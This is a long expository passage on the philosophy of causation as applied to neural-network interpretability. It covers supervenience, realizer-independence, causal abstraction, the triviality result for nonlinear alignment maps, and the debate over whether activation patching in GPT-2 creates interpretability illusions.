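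Stern and Eva also describe a compromise, which lets a researcher omit the base only when it provides no further information about the effect once the higher-level variable is known. They illustrate it with Kim's example of jade, a name shared by two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A chemist predicting whether a stone will scratch a steel nail needs to know which mineral it is, but a jeweler predicting its price does not if nobody in the market can tell the two apart. The feature-level claim is that z meets this condition. A researcher might be allowed to omit h when studying whether the model refuses, but would have to include it when studying the exact wording. Stern and Eva concede that few higher-level variables in the sciences meet this standard. Productivity probably does not, because an economist would learn more about growth from the hours worked and the value of the output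 than from productivity alone.

This restriction applies to patching experiments even under the usual rule. Suppose a researcher copies whole vectors from many source runs into one prompt. The choice of source run changes z and also affects the logits through the remainder, so it is an ordinary common cause and the set must include it. But the choice of source run also determines z, so once the set includes it, z adds no information and the arrow from z to the logits is removed. The arrow can remain only if the choice of source run affects the logits solely through z. Whichever rule the researcher adopts, data from full patches can support an arrow from z only when combined with evidence for the feature-level claim.

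### Loosening supervenience

All of these arguments assume that the base completely fixes the higher-level variable. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, propose giving up this assumption. On their definition, each mental state still needs a realizer, and different mental states must go with different probabilities for at least one realizer. But a single brain state may be compatible with more than one mental state.

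In Gebharter and Sekatskaya's example, a mental variable has two values, m₁ and m₂, and its base has four, p₁ to p₄. The probability of m₁ is 0.75 given p₁, 0.5 given p₂, 0.25 given p₃ and 0 given p₄. Someone could then change the mental state from m₁ to m₂ while the brain state remained p₂. This would allow the kind of experiment in the table's last row, where the higher-level variable changes and its base does not. They compare the proposal to a change in how philosophers think about causation. Philosophers once thought that causes must necessitate their effects, and many now accept that causes may only make their effects more probable. Gebharter and Sekatskaya claim that probabilistic supervenience is possible, not that minds are actually related to brains this way.

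This option is not available for z because, given h, z equals w·h with probability 1. The randomness in a chatbot's replies enters when the program picks a token, after it has computed the logits. If two computers round the same dot product differently, at least one has calculated z slightly wrong. When a probe identifies a prompt's topic from h with 90 percent accuracy, the uncertainty is about the prompt, which came before h and does not supervene on it.

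An incomplete description of the base can make the relation look probabilistic. If a researcher records only the first entry of h, and it is 1, z might be 2 or 4, depending on whether the second entry is 1 or 3. The researcher could raise z from 2 to 4 without changing the recorded entry, but only by changing the second, so the realizer would still change even though the records would not show it.

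Even a feature only loosely tied to h could not change the next layer unless the activations also changed. Gebharter and Sekatskaya acknowledge that their proposal can conflict with the principle that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If the brain state is sufficient for an action, changing the mental state alone cannot change the action. They say that a supporter of mental causation can either abandon the principle or hold that mental states affect only other mental states. In a network, the principle holds because the next layer reads only activation vectors, so the first option is unavailable. The second doesn't help, because a later feature's value is an exact function of a later vector.

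### Parts instead of causes

Some philosophers who study mechanistic explanation draw a different lesson from fat-handed interventions. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing the organized activities of its parts. Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* asks how neuroscientists can tell which parts belong to the mechanism for a given phenomenon. Craver calls such parts *constitutively relevant* and proposes a test of *mutual manipulability*. A part belongs if intervening on it changes the phenomenon and intervening on the phenomenon changes the part. Blood flow in the brain increases during many mental tasks, for example, but preventing the increase does not prevent people from doing the task, so the increase isn't part of the mechanism.

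Craver's test requires interventions in Woodward's strict sense. But a phenomenon supervenes on the activities of its parts, so nothing can change the phenomenon without also changing some of those activities. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that within Woodward's theory, the test implies either that no part is ever constitutively relevant or that constitution is a kind of causation, which Craver denied. In *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Romero (2015) resolves the tension by treating experiments on the whole as fat-handed interventions. These experiments change the phenomenon and its parts together, so they give no reason to believe that either level causes changes in the other.

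In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, Baumgartner and Casini treat the failure to separate a phenomenon from its parts as the mark of constitution. They look for a set of parts where any change to the phenomenon also changes at least one part. The set must contain no superfluous parts, and the link must hold no matter how many other causes of the phenomenon researchers discover. Common causes could explain any particular correlation between the phenomenon and its parts, but not why every attempt to separate them fails. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the best explanation is that the parts make up the phenomenon.

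Suppose activation vectors have three entries and the feature value z is defined by w = (1, 1, 0). Every change to z changes the first or second entry, and neither entry is enough alone, because a researcher can change z through the other. The required set therefore contains only the first two entries. This is correct, but anyone could have read it from w. The definition of z already explains why z cannot change without a change in h, so that fact needs no further explanation. And because the direction that a probe finds usually gives some weight to nearly every entry, the test would often return the whole vector.

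On the constitutive reading, the changes that a direction patch makes to h and z don't cause each other. This doesn't help answer the causal question of what the patch does to later layers.

### Which components belong to a circuit

Constitutive relevance is more useful for studying circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task in a network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers investigate complex networks as biologists investigate organisms, by finding the functionally relevant components and working out how they are organized. Researchers have to find out which attention heads belong to the circuit for, say, continuing a numbered list, because the components of a circuit are not given by definition.

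Backup heads make it difficult to tell from single ablations which heads belong to a circuit. Kidneys pose the same problem in physiology. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may change nothing, yet both belong to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini count both as parts of it because each belongs to at least one set that meets their conditions. By the same reasoning, a backup head can belong to a circuit even if ablating it alone has no effect.

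In *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) replaced the original test with one that avoids interventions on the phenomenon as a whole. They treat a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between the two. A component qualifies if inhibiting it disrupts the output, stimulating it produces the output, and it becomes active when the input leads to the output normally. The levels of activity must also match across the experiments. Patching studies of circuits often collect similar evidence by corrupting a head's activations in a working run, restoring them in a corrupted run, and recording what the head does on ordinary prompts.

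Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. That is a serious problem for a theory of constitution, but circuit researchers need not worry about it, because a head and the model's output are distinct. An experimenter can set one without thereby setting the other, so ordinary causal evidence can show that information passes through the head.

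Their other objection does matter for circuits, because a component can pass all of these tests without carrying information from the input to the output. Suppose that on one kind of prompt, a head is active whatever the relevant part of the input is, and corrupting or restoring it changes the output. On another kind, the input controls the head's activity, but that activity has no effect on later layers. A researcher who combined these results would wrongly conclude that the head passes information along. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background conditions the same throughout the test. For a circuit, the researcher would use one kind of prompt, block the other routes by holding their activations fixed, vary the input, and check whether the output still changes.

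## When the effect depends on which realizer was set

Patching can show whether a feature's effect depends on which activation vector realizes it, though it cannot show whether the feature has an influence separate from that of the activations. The same question arises in medicine. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and who therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol includes both LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so trials of different diets give different results.

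Spirtes and Scheines give two versions of the example, one in which the components have opposite effects and one in which only the total matters.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, first version | Heart disease, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently, and the overall rate of heart disease is about 48 percent. Setting everyone's total to medium could raise the rate to 80 percent or cut it to 10 percent, depending on how it is done. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is about 61 percent because most of them have high LDL, but neither way of setting the total gives that rate.

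Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation *ambiguous*. A researcher who wants to report the effect of a medium total could give both figures, weight them by how likely each realizer is, or answer "can't tell". Reporting one figure as *the* effect is misleading. A randomized trial of a single diet does this, and its data would not show that the result depended on the diet.

In the second version, setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease in the example, whose probability is 20 percent when HDL is low and 90 percent when it is high, so the same manipulation has an ambiguous effect on that disease.

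Woodward used total cholesterol to argue that an experimenter need not hold realizers fixed. That can be right, but different realizers of the same total may still have different effects.

### The same sum in a network

Total cholesterol is the sum of two numbers, which makes it the feature value for the direction (1, 1). In the toy network with w = (1, 1), the vector h = (1, 1) gives z = 2, and a researcher can raise z to 4 by setting h to (2, 2), (3, 1) or (1, 3). Consider two possible outputs, where h₁ and h₂ are the entries of h:

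| h | z | y = 3h₁ + 3h₂ | y = 4h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 12 | −2 |

For the first output, it doesn't matter how the researcher raises z. For the second, raising z from 2 to 4 can increase the output by 2 or by 8, or reduce it by 4. A researcher who used only direction patches would get perfectly repeatable results and not notice this variation, because a direction patch from (1, 1) always gives (2, 2).

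Holding other things equal does not give z a single definite effect on the second output, because the size and even the sign of the effect depend on which things are held equal. The formula 4h₁ − 2h₂ is the same as z + 3(h₁ − h₂), so each unit of z adds 1 to the output if h₁ − h₂ stays the same. If h₁ stays the same instead, each unit of z subtracts 2, and if h₂ stays the same, it adds 4. With the first output, each unit of z adds 3 in all three cases.

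### Realizer-independence

Let Y(h) be the output when the activation vector is h and everything else the later layers read stays fixed. The output is *realizer-independent* over a set S of activation vectors if, for any h and h′ in S,

w·h = w·h′ implies Y(h) = Y(h′)

Equivalently, there is a function g such that Y(h) = g(w·h) for every h in S. If the output is random, the condition applies to its probability distribution. Woodward calls the condition *conditional irrelevance*.

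For an output of the form a·h, with S containing all vectors, the condition holds only if a is a multiple of w. For example, (3, 3) is a multiple of w = (1, 1), but (4, −2) is not. For a smooth nonlinear output, the gradient must be parallel to w wherever it is nonzero, so a randomly chosen direction would almost never meet the condition.

Statisticians often assume that such exact coincidences do not occur. Spirtes and Scheines point out that the causal faithfulness principle, a standard assumption in methods that infer causes from data, rules out their second version of the cholesterol example, so they weaken the principle to allow it. The coincidence is less surprising in a network, because two connections can have the same weight for a reason. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network that receives two pairs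 of symbols, coded as zeros and ones, and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Two hidden units respond to the first pair. Their values are (0, 0) if the symbols match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if the symbols differ, depending on which symbol is the larger number. Each unit in the next layer gives these two units equal weight, so only their sum matters, and swapping (1, 0) for (0, 1) cannot change the answer.

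The condition is easier to meet for a coarse output. Suppose a model computes y = z + 0.1(h₁ − h₂) and refuses whenever y is above 3. The value of y always depends on which realizer was set. But when z is 4, the model refuses unless h₁ − h₂ is −10 or lower, so most realizers produce a refusal. When z is 3, the model refuses only if h₁ is greater than h₂. A feature can therefore determine whether a model refuses in clear cases but not in borderline ones.

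### Testing for it

To test for realizer-independence, a researcher can hold z fixed, swap in remainders from runs on other prompts, and see whether the output changes. Repeating this at several values of z lets the researcher compare the spread of outputs at one value with the change from one value to the next. At z = 4 in the toy network, the first output has no spread and the second has a spread of 12, six times the effect a researcher would measure with a direction patch from (1, 1).

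Arbitrary remainders may produce vectors that the model never computes on real text. A change in output that occurs only with such vectors is weaker evidence against the feature than a change that occurs between ordinary prompts.

Passing the test does not by itself show that the direction represents the intended concept. The direction (4, −2) passes easily for the second output because the feature value is that output. In any network, a "feature" defined as whatever answer the later layers would give passes for the same reason. The feature must also follow the concept across inputs, for example by being high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones.

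If a direction does follow the concept, passing the test supports the feature-level claim, which is that the effect doesn't depend on the realizer across a wider set of vectors than those tested. Passing doesn't support the autonomy claim, because someone who thinks that only activations have effects would expect the same result.

### The right amount of detail

Stephen Yablo, who devised the example of the pigeon that pecks at red things, argued that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. Being scarlet is too specific to be the cause of the pecking, and being colored is too general. By this standard, z is the right cause of the output 3h₁ + 3h₂, and the exact vector is too specific. For the output 4h₁ − 2h₂, z is too general, because vectors with the same z can produce different outputs.

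List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, draw a stronger conclusion. They understand causes as difference-makers, so that, roughly, X causes Y if Y would occur with X and not without it. They argue that whether a realizer deprives a higher-level property of its effects then depends on the facts of the case, and that one version of the exclusion principle even supports the causal autonomy of some higher-level properties. Suppose h is (2, 2) and the first output is 12. If h had been (3, 1), the output would still have been 12, so the difference-maker was z being 4 rather than h being exactly (2, 2).

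This gives z a role that the exact vector lacks. But the fact that z was 4 is itself a fact about h. Like Rellihan's weaker notion of autonomy, this kind of autonomy is compatible with reducing the feature to the activations, so it doesn't support the autonomy claim.

In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro agrees with List and Menzies that Kim's exclusion problem depends on a biased conception of causation. But he thinks they place too much weight on the distinction between properties that are sensitive to how they are realized and properties that are not. In a trained network, the difference is probably a matter of degree, since few directions are likely to be completely insensitive to how they are realized.

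Practical considerations partly determine how much sensitivity is tolerable. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, calls a variable *heterogeneous* with respect to an effect if different ways of setting it to the same value have significantly different results, even when the interventions are otherwise ideal. Adjusting for confounders does not solve this problem. If an experimenter holds HDL fixed while changing total cholesterol, the experiment tests the effect of LDL instead. The usual remedy is to replace total cholesterol with HDL and LDL as separate variables.

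Dong would sometimes keep a coarse variable, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases than the finest ones. Biodiversity, for example, tends to correlate with ecosystem stability, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Diversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among ecosystems with similar interactions. Similarly, a refusal direction might have a uniform effect on requests in English and a different effect on requests in code. A researcher could then keep the feature and state which prompts the claim covers.

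### Causal abstraction

Realizer-independence concerns a single feature and a single output. The theory of causal abstraction extends the idea to whole algorithms. It compares a low-level causal model L, which for a network contains all the activations, with a high-level model H, which has a few variables that a person can understand. A state map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the high-level variables. An intervention map, ω, translates changes to the activations into changes to those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the central condition as

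τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under the intervention i, and Run gives the values from running a model. The two operations must commute, meaning that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

For the toy network with output 3h₁ + 3h₂, let H contain z and y, with y = 3z. The state map adds the entries of h to get z and leaves y unchanged. The intervention "set h to (3, 1)" becomes "set z to 4", and both models then output 12.

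The condition fails when the network computes y = 4h₁ − 2h₂. The interventions "set h to (2, 2)" and "set h to (3, 1)" both become "set z to 4", and H can have only one output for that intervention. The network outputs 4 under the first and 10 under the second, so no formula for y in terms of z can match both. If the condition holds for every intervention on h, and the state map doesn't change the output, the output must be realizer-independent.

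Whether a network passes depends on which interventions the condition covers. If it covers only direction patches from (1, 1), even the second network passes, with y = z. A similar gap exists for the inputs. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, recount Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's observation that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a mismatch between two models' mechanisms. Beckers and Halpern therefore required that a match be available for every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions.

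*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition also doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is represented. A *constructive* abstraction specifies this by assigning each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. In the small network that compares pairs of symbols, the variable for whether the first pair matches is assigned the two hidden units that respond to that pair.

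Researchers can't try every intervention on a language model, so they test a sample. They choose a pair of inputs, set a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on the second input, make the corresponding patch in the network, and compare the outputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) as the proportion of pairs for which the outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues use IIA to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

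Any bias in the choice of inputs also biases IIA. Suppose an algorithm outputs "yes" when z is 4, and the network outputs "yes" when 4h₁ − 2h₂ is positive. If (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3) occur equally often, they agree in two cases out of three, so the IIA is 67 percent. If the sampled inputs never produce (1, 3), the IIA is 100 percent. A high score therefore supports realizer-independence only for the kinds of vectors that the sampled patches create.

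### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to answer an old question in the philosophy of mind: when does a physical system carry out a particular computation, rather than just produce the same answers? An early proposal required the system's states to correspond to the states of the computation and occur in the same order. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such correspondences are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied by requiring the system's parts to mirror the causal structure of the computation.

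Geiger, Harding and Icard make that requirement exact. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a suitable *translation* (a reversible change of variables). Translation is necessary because trained networks spread information over many neurons. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network trained to compare pairs of objects. They could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but could match them after rotating the axes of activation space.

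The account also connects computation with representation. A part of the network represents "the two shapes are the same" if it carries that information, the network uses the information in the task, and the part can misrepresent whether the shapes are the same. A successful abstraction gives evidence that the network uses the information, which a probe alone does not. It also supports a causal explanation, because the algorithm predicts what the network would do if someone changed an intermediate judgment.

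But the account depends on which translations are suitable. Suppose a circuit has one component that checks whether the first pair matches, and another that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies the second component. A reversible change of variables can turn this circuit into the two-step algorithm, with a new variable that records whether the two components agree. If that counts as a suitable translation, the circuit compares the two pairs separately and then combines the results, even though its first component doesn't affect the output. To set the algorithm's first variable, an experimenter would have to rewrite the rule the second component uses to compute its answer.

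### When any network matches any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. They consider only patches whose values come from running the models on real inputs, as most experiments do. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
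2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Each layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The translation works much like a lookup table. Because each vector identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can rearrange activation space so that one coordinate holds whatever value the algorithm assigns to that input. When a patch changes this coordinate, the map converts the result into a vector from which the later layers compute the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The network need not have used the algorithm's variable before the researcher introduced the map.

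The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to train one. They used a small three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer represents the separate comparisons there. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was near its maximum in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map achieved an IIA of over 80 percent. However, training a map did not always succeed. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, IIA stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map.

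They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step, including before training began.

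These scores cannot be evidence that the models implement the algorithm, since a model with random weights does not implement it in any useful sense. The nonlinear map is a trained network and can supply the structure that the researcher hopes to find in the model.

### Replies to the triviality result

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, as researchers would want from a measure of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard say they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a nonlinear representation. But a method that assumes linearity cannot test that assumption, and there is evidence of nonlinear representations in other networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find the linear result suggestive but admit they cannot formally justify the intuition.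 They advise using only linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise reporting how accuracy varies with the complexity of the map.

Researchers can also fix the map before looking at the results. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this for smaller versions of a network, using a map that keeps some activations and drops the rest. Because nothing in this map is learned, it cannot add an algorithm that the network lacks. A feature direction that a researcher finds with a probe and then keeps fixed has a similar advantage over one trained to make patches succeed.

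Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They argue that even a contorted translation provides control, because it specifies which changes to the network will produce the results that the algorithm predicts. But it may lack explanatory value. People who ask how a network solves a task usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training, and a translation fitted to known cases may be useless for that.

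An experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. The nonlinear map had low accuracy on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had done well on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set was too easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite more positive evidence from Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate the variables a model uses to check whether a price lies between two numbers. Knowing whether the model was using those variables helped predict whether it would answer correctly when incidental details of the question changed, such as the currency.

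Appealing to new cases makes the claim testable again, but it also changes the claim. A network is nearly guaranteed to implement an algorithm under some map, but that map might not predict the effects of patches on new inputs. The feature-level claim needs evidence that it does.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output, so that they look like a single causal feature.

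For example, suppose the first entry of h records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the later layers ignore it. The second entry controls the verb, which is plural if the entry is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "woman" gives (1, −0.5). With w = (1, 1), the feature values are −1.5 and 0.5. A direction patch from the "woman" run into the "man" run raises z by 2 and changes h to (0, 0.5), so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The result wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

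Comparing two vectors with the same z shows the mistake. The patched vector (0, 0.5) and the "woman" run's own vector (1, −0.5) both have z = 0.5, but the first gives "are" and the second gives "is". The patch succeeded because it set an unusual realizer of z = 0.5.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this gender feature in Pythia-1b with a map that rotates activation space and then applies a further linear transformation to just two coordinates. That feature is implausible, but they found a more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, a variable for carrying the one, which an earlier benchmark had suggested a model might use. Patching this variable could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as if the model had failed to carry. Yet removing the two-dimensional subspace containing it reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly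 needs the variable for addition, but not proof, because other components may have compensated for the loss.

They also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. The patch sets only the first coordinate, so a researcher who held that coordinate fixed and varied the second would see the tens digit change. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, however, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced the right verbs, and one direction could both distinguish singular from plural subjects and control the verb.

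## Experiments on what patching and steering disturb

The gender feature in Pythia-1b had a precedent in a 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching along one direction can change a network's output as if a feature had changed, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Such a direction is the sum of a *disconnected* part, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, and a *dormant* part, which can affect the output but has almost the same value on both inputs. Patching along either part alone therefore does almost nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part too, which changes the output.

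They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. On the input x it computes h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. With the direction w = (1, 1, 0), patching from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1 raises the feature value from 1 to 5 and changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the third entry is still 1. The output changed only because the patch made the second entry nonzero, which never happens on an ordinary run, and this off-target change is the avoidable kind of fat-handedness.

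### The name task in GPT-2 Small

The same pattern occurs in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". An earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. The MLP block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads. An MLP block expands each vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result. Wang and colleagues found that this block contributes little to the task. It compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so it has at least 2,304 dimensions of disconnected directions, along which a change cannot affect its output.

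Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates. Each patch came from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order. They measured how much the patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the wrong name had the higher logit, on average, after the patch.

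| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |

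Removing the unreadable part of the direction in the residual stream preserves most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole vector has a similar effect. But removing the disconnected part of the direction in the MLP block eliminates most of that direction's effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer.

The MLP block might instead contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely. When they replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block learned. By their argument, such a direction should also exist in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of those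 blocks contained signals that cancel out.

They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This helps explain a finding by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights. They had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This is not a defect if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

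### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and regard the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the directions.

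Wu and colleagues' main objection is that good directions also fail the test for an illusion. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third entry carries the signal. But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising the third entry by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output the same. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching from 5 into 1 along this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

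That figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. A direction patch divides by w·w, and with that correction the patch along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but here it weakens it. Rescaling still doesn't show that the test works, because the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) passes too. The copying network has a single output, so both directions have the same connected part once it is rescaled. The test can distinguish directions only when the next step has many outputs, as in GPT-2's MLP block.

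Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments, because the logit gap can shrink without changing any answers. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the gap falls by about half but the answer stays the same. They therefore interpret the 4.2 percent of switched answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that closes half the gap matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. GPT-2 Small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and reducing the logit gap by 46.7 percent would lower them to about 6 to 1, a much larger change than in Wu and colleagues' example.

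Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the name task.

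The two groups agree on the basic measurements. In their replication, Wu and colleagues switched about 70 percent of answers with a direction in the running sum and about 4 percent with one in the MLP block. Both groups therefore conclude that GPT-2 Small does not store the order of the names in the MLP block. They disagree about whether a large disconnected part is itself a reason to dismiss a direction.

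Tests of the output alone can't settle this for the copying network. Patching along (1, 1, 0) only produces vectors of the form (a + b, b, a). For all of these, the output equals the feature value, a + 2b, so it is realizer-independent. The third entry passes the same test on the vectors produced by patching it, such as (1, 0, 5). But each direction fails on the vectors produced by patching the other. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (3, 2, 1) have the same third entry but give the outputs 1 and 5. Similarly, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 5) have the same value along (1, 1, 0) but give the outputs 1 and 5.

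The third entry is preferable because the second is always zero in ordinary runs. This reason depends on the choice of axes, since Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They respond to this problem by arguing that in a real model such a rotation would mix the activations of separate components, which seem to do different jobs. So the patch along (1, 1, 0) supports the edit claim, but a claim about how the network normally works also requires evidence from normal runs.

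### Activations that the network never produces

Grant and colleagues treat dormant pathways as one case of a wider problem in which interventions create activation vectors unlike those the network computes on real inputs. They compared natural and altered vectors for three methods: adding a difference between averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search. They measured the gap with the *earth mover's distance*, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the altered vectors were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other. This shows that the problem is common, but it doesn't show that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

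Some of these divergences are harmless because they lie in the behavioral null-space, where changes do not affect the output. For example, suppose later layers respond only to whether a feature value is positive. A patch that lowers the value from 3 to 1 may create a combination of features that no input produces, but the output will stay the same.

A small circuit with two classes of input, A and B, illustrates the harmful case. It has three hidden units and chooses A if any of them is active. On natural A inputs only the first or second unit is active, and on B inputs none is. As in the earlier steering example, adding the difference between the classes' averages turns the B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The circuit then chooses A, as a researcher would hope, but it does so because the patch activates the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The nearest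 mixture of natural A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units. The successful patch therefore doesn't show how the circuit recognizes A.

Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third answer, C, and a signal from the context. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, no natural input produces C, but the patched vector does. With a weaker signal, the patched circuit still answers A, so a researcher who tested only those contexts would miss the problem. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is not feasible.

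Their remedy adds a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For each patch, they average natural vectors that already have the feature values the patch should produce, and penalize the patched vector for its distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the share of patches that gave the predicted output. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. Directions trained this way also worked better on a held-out group of classes.

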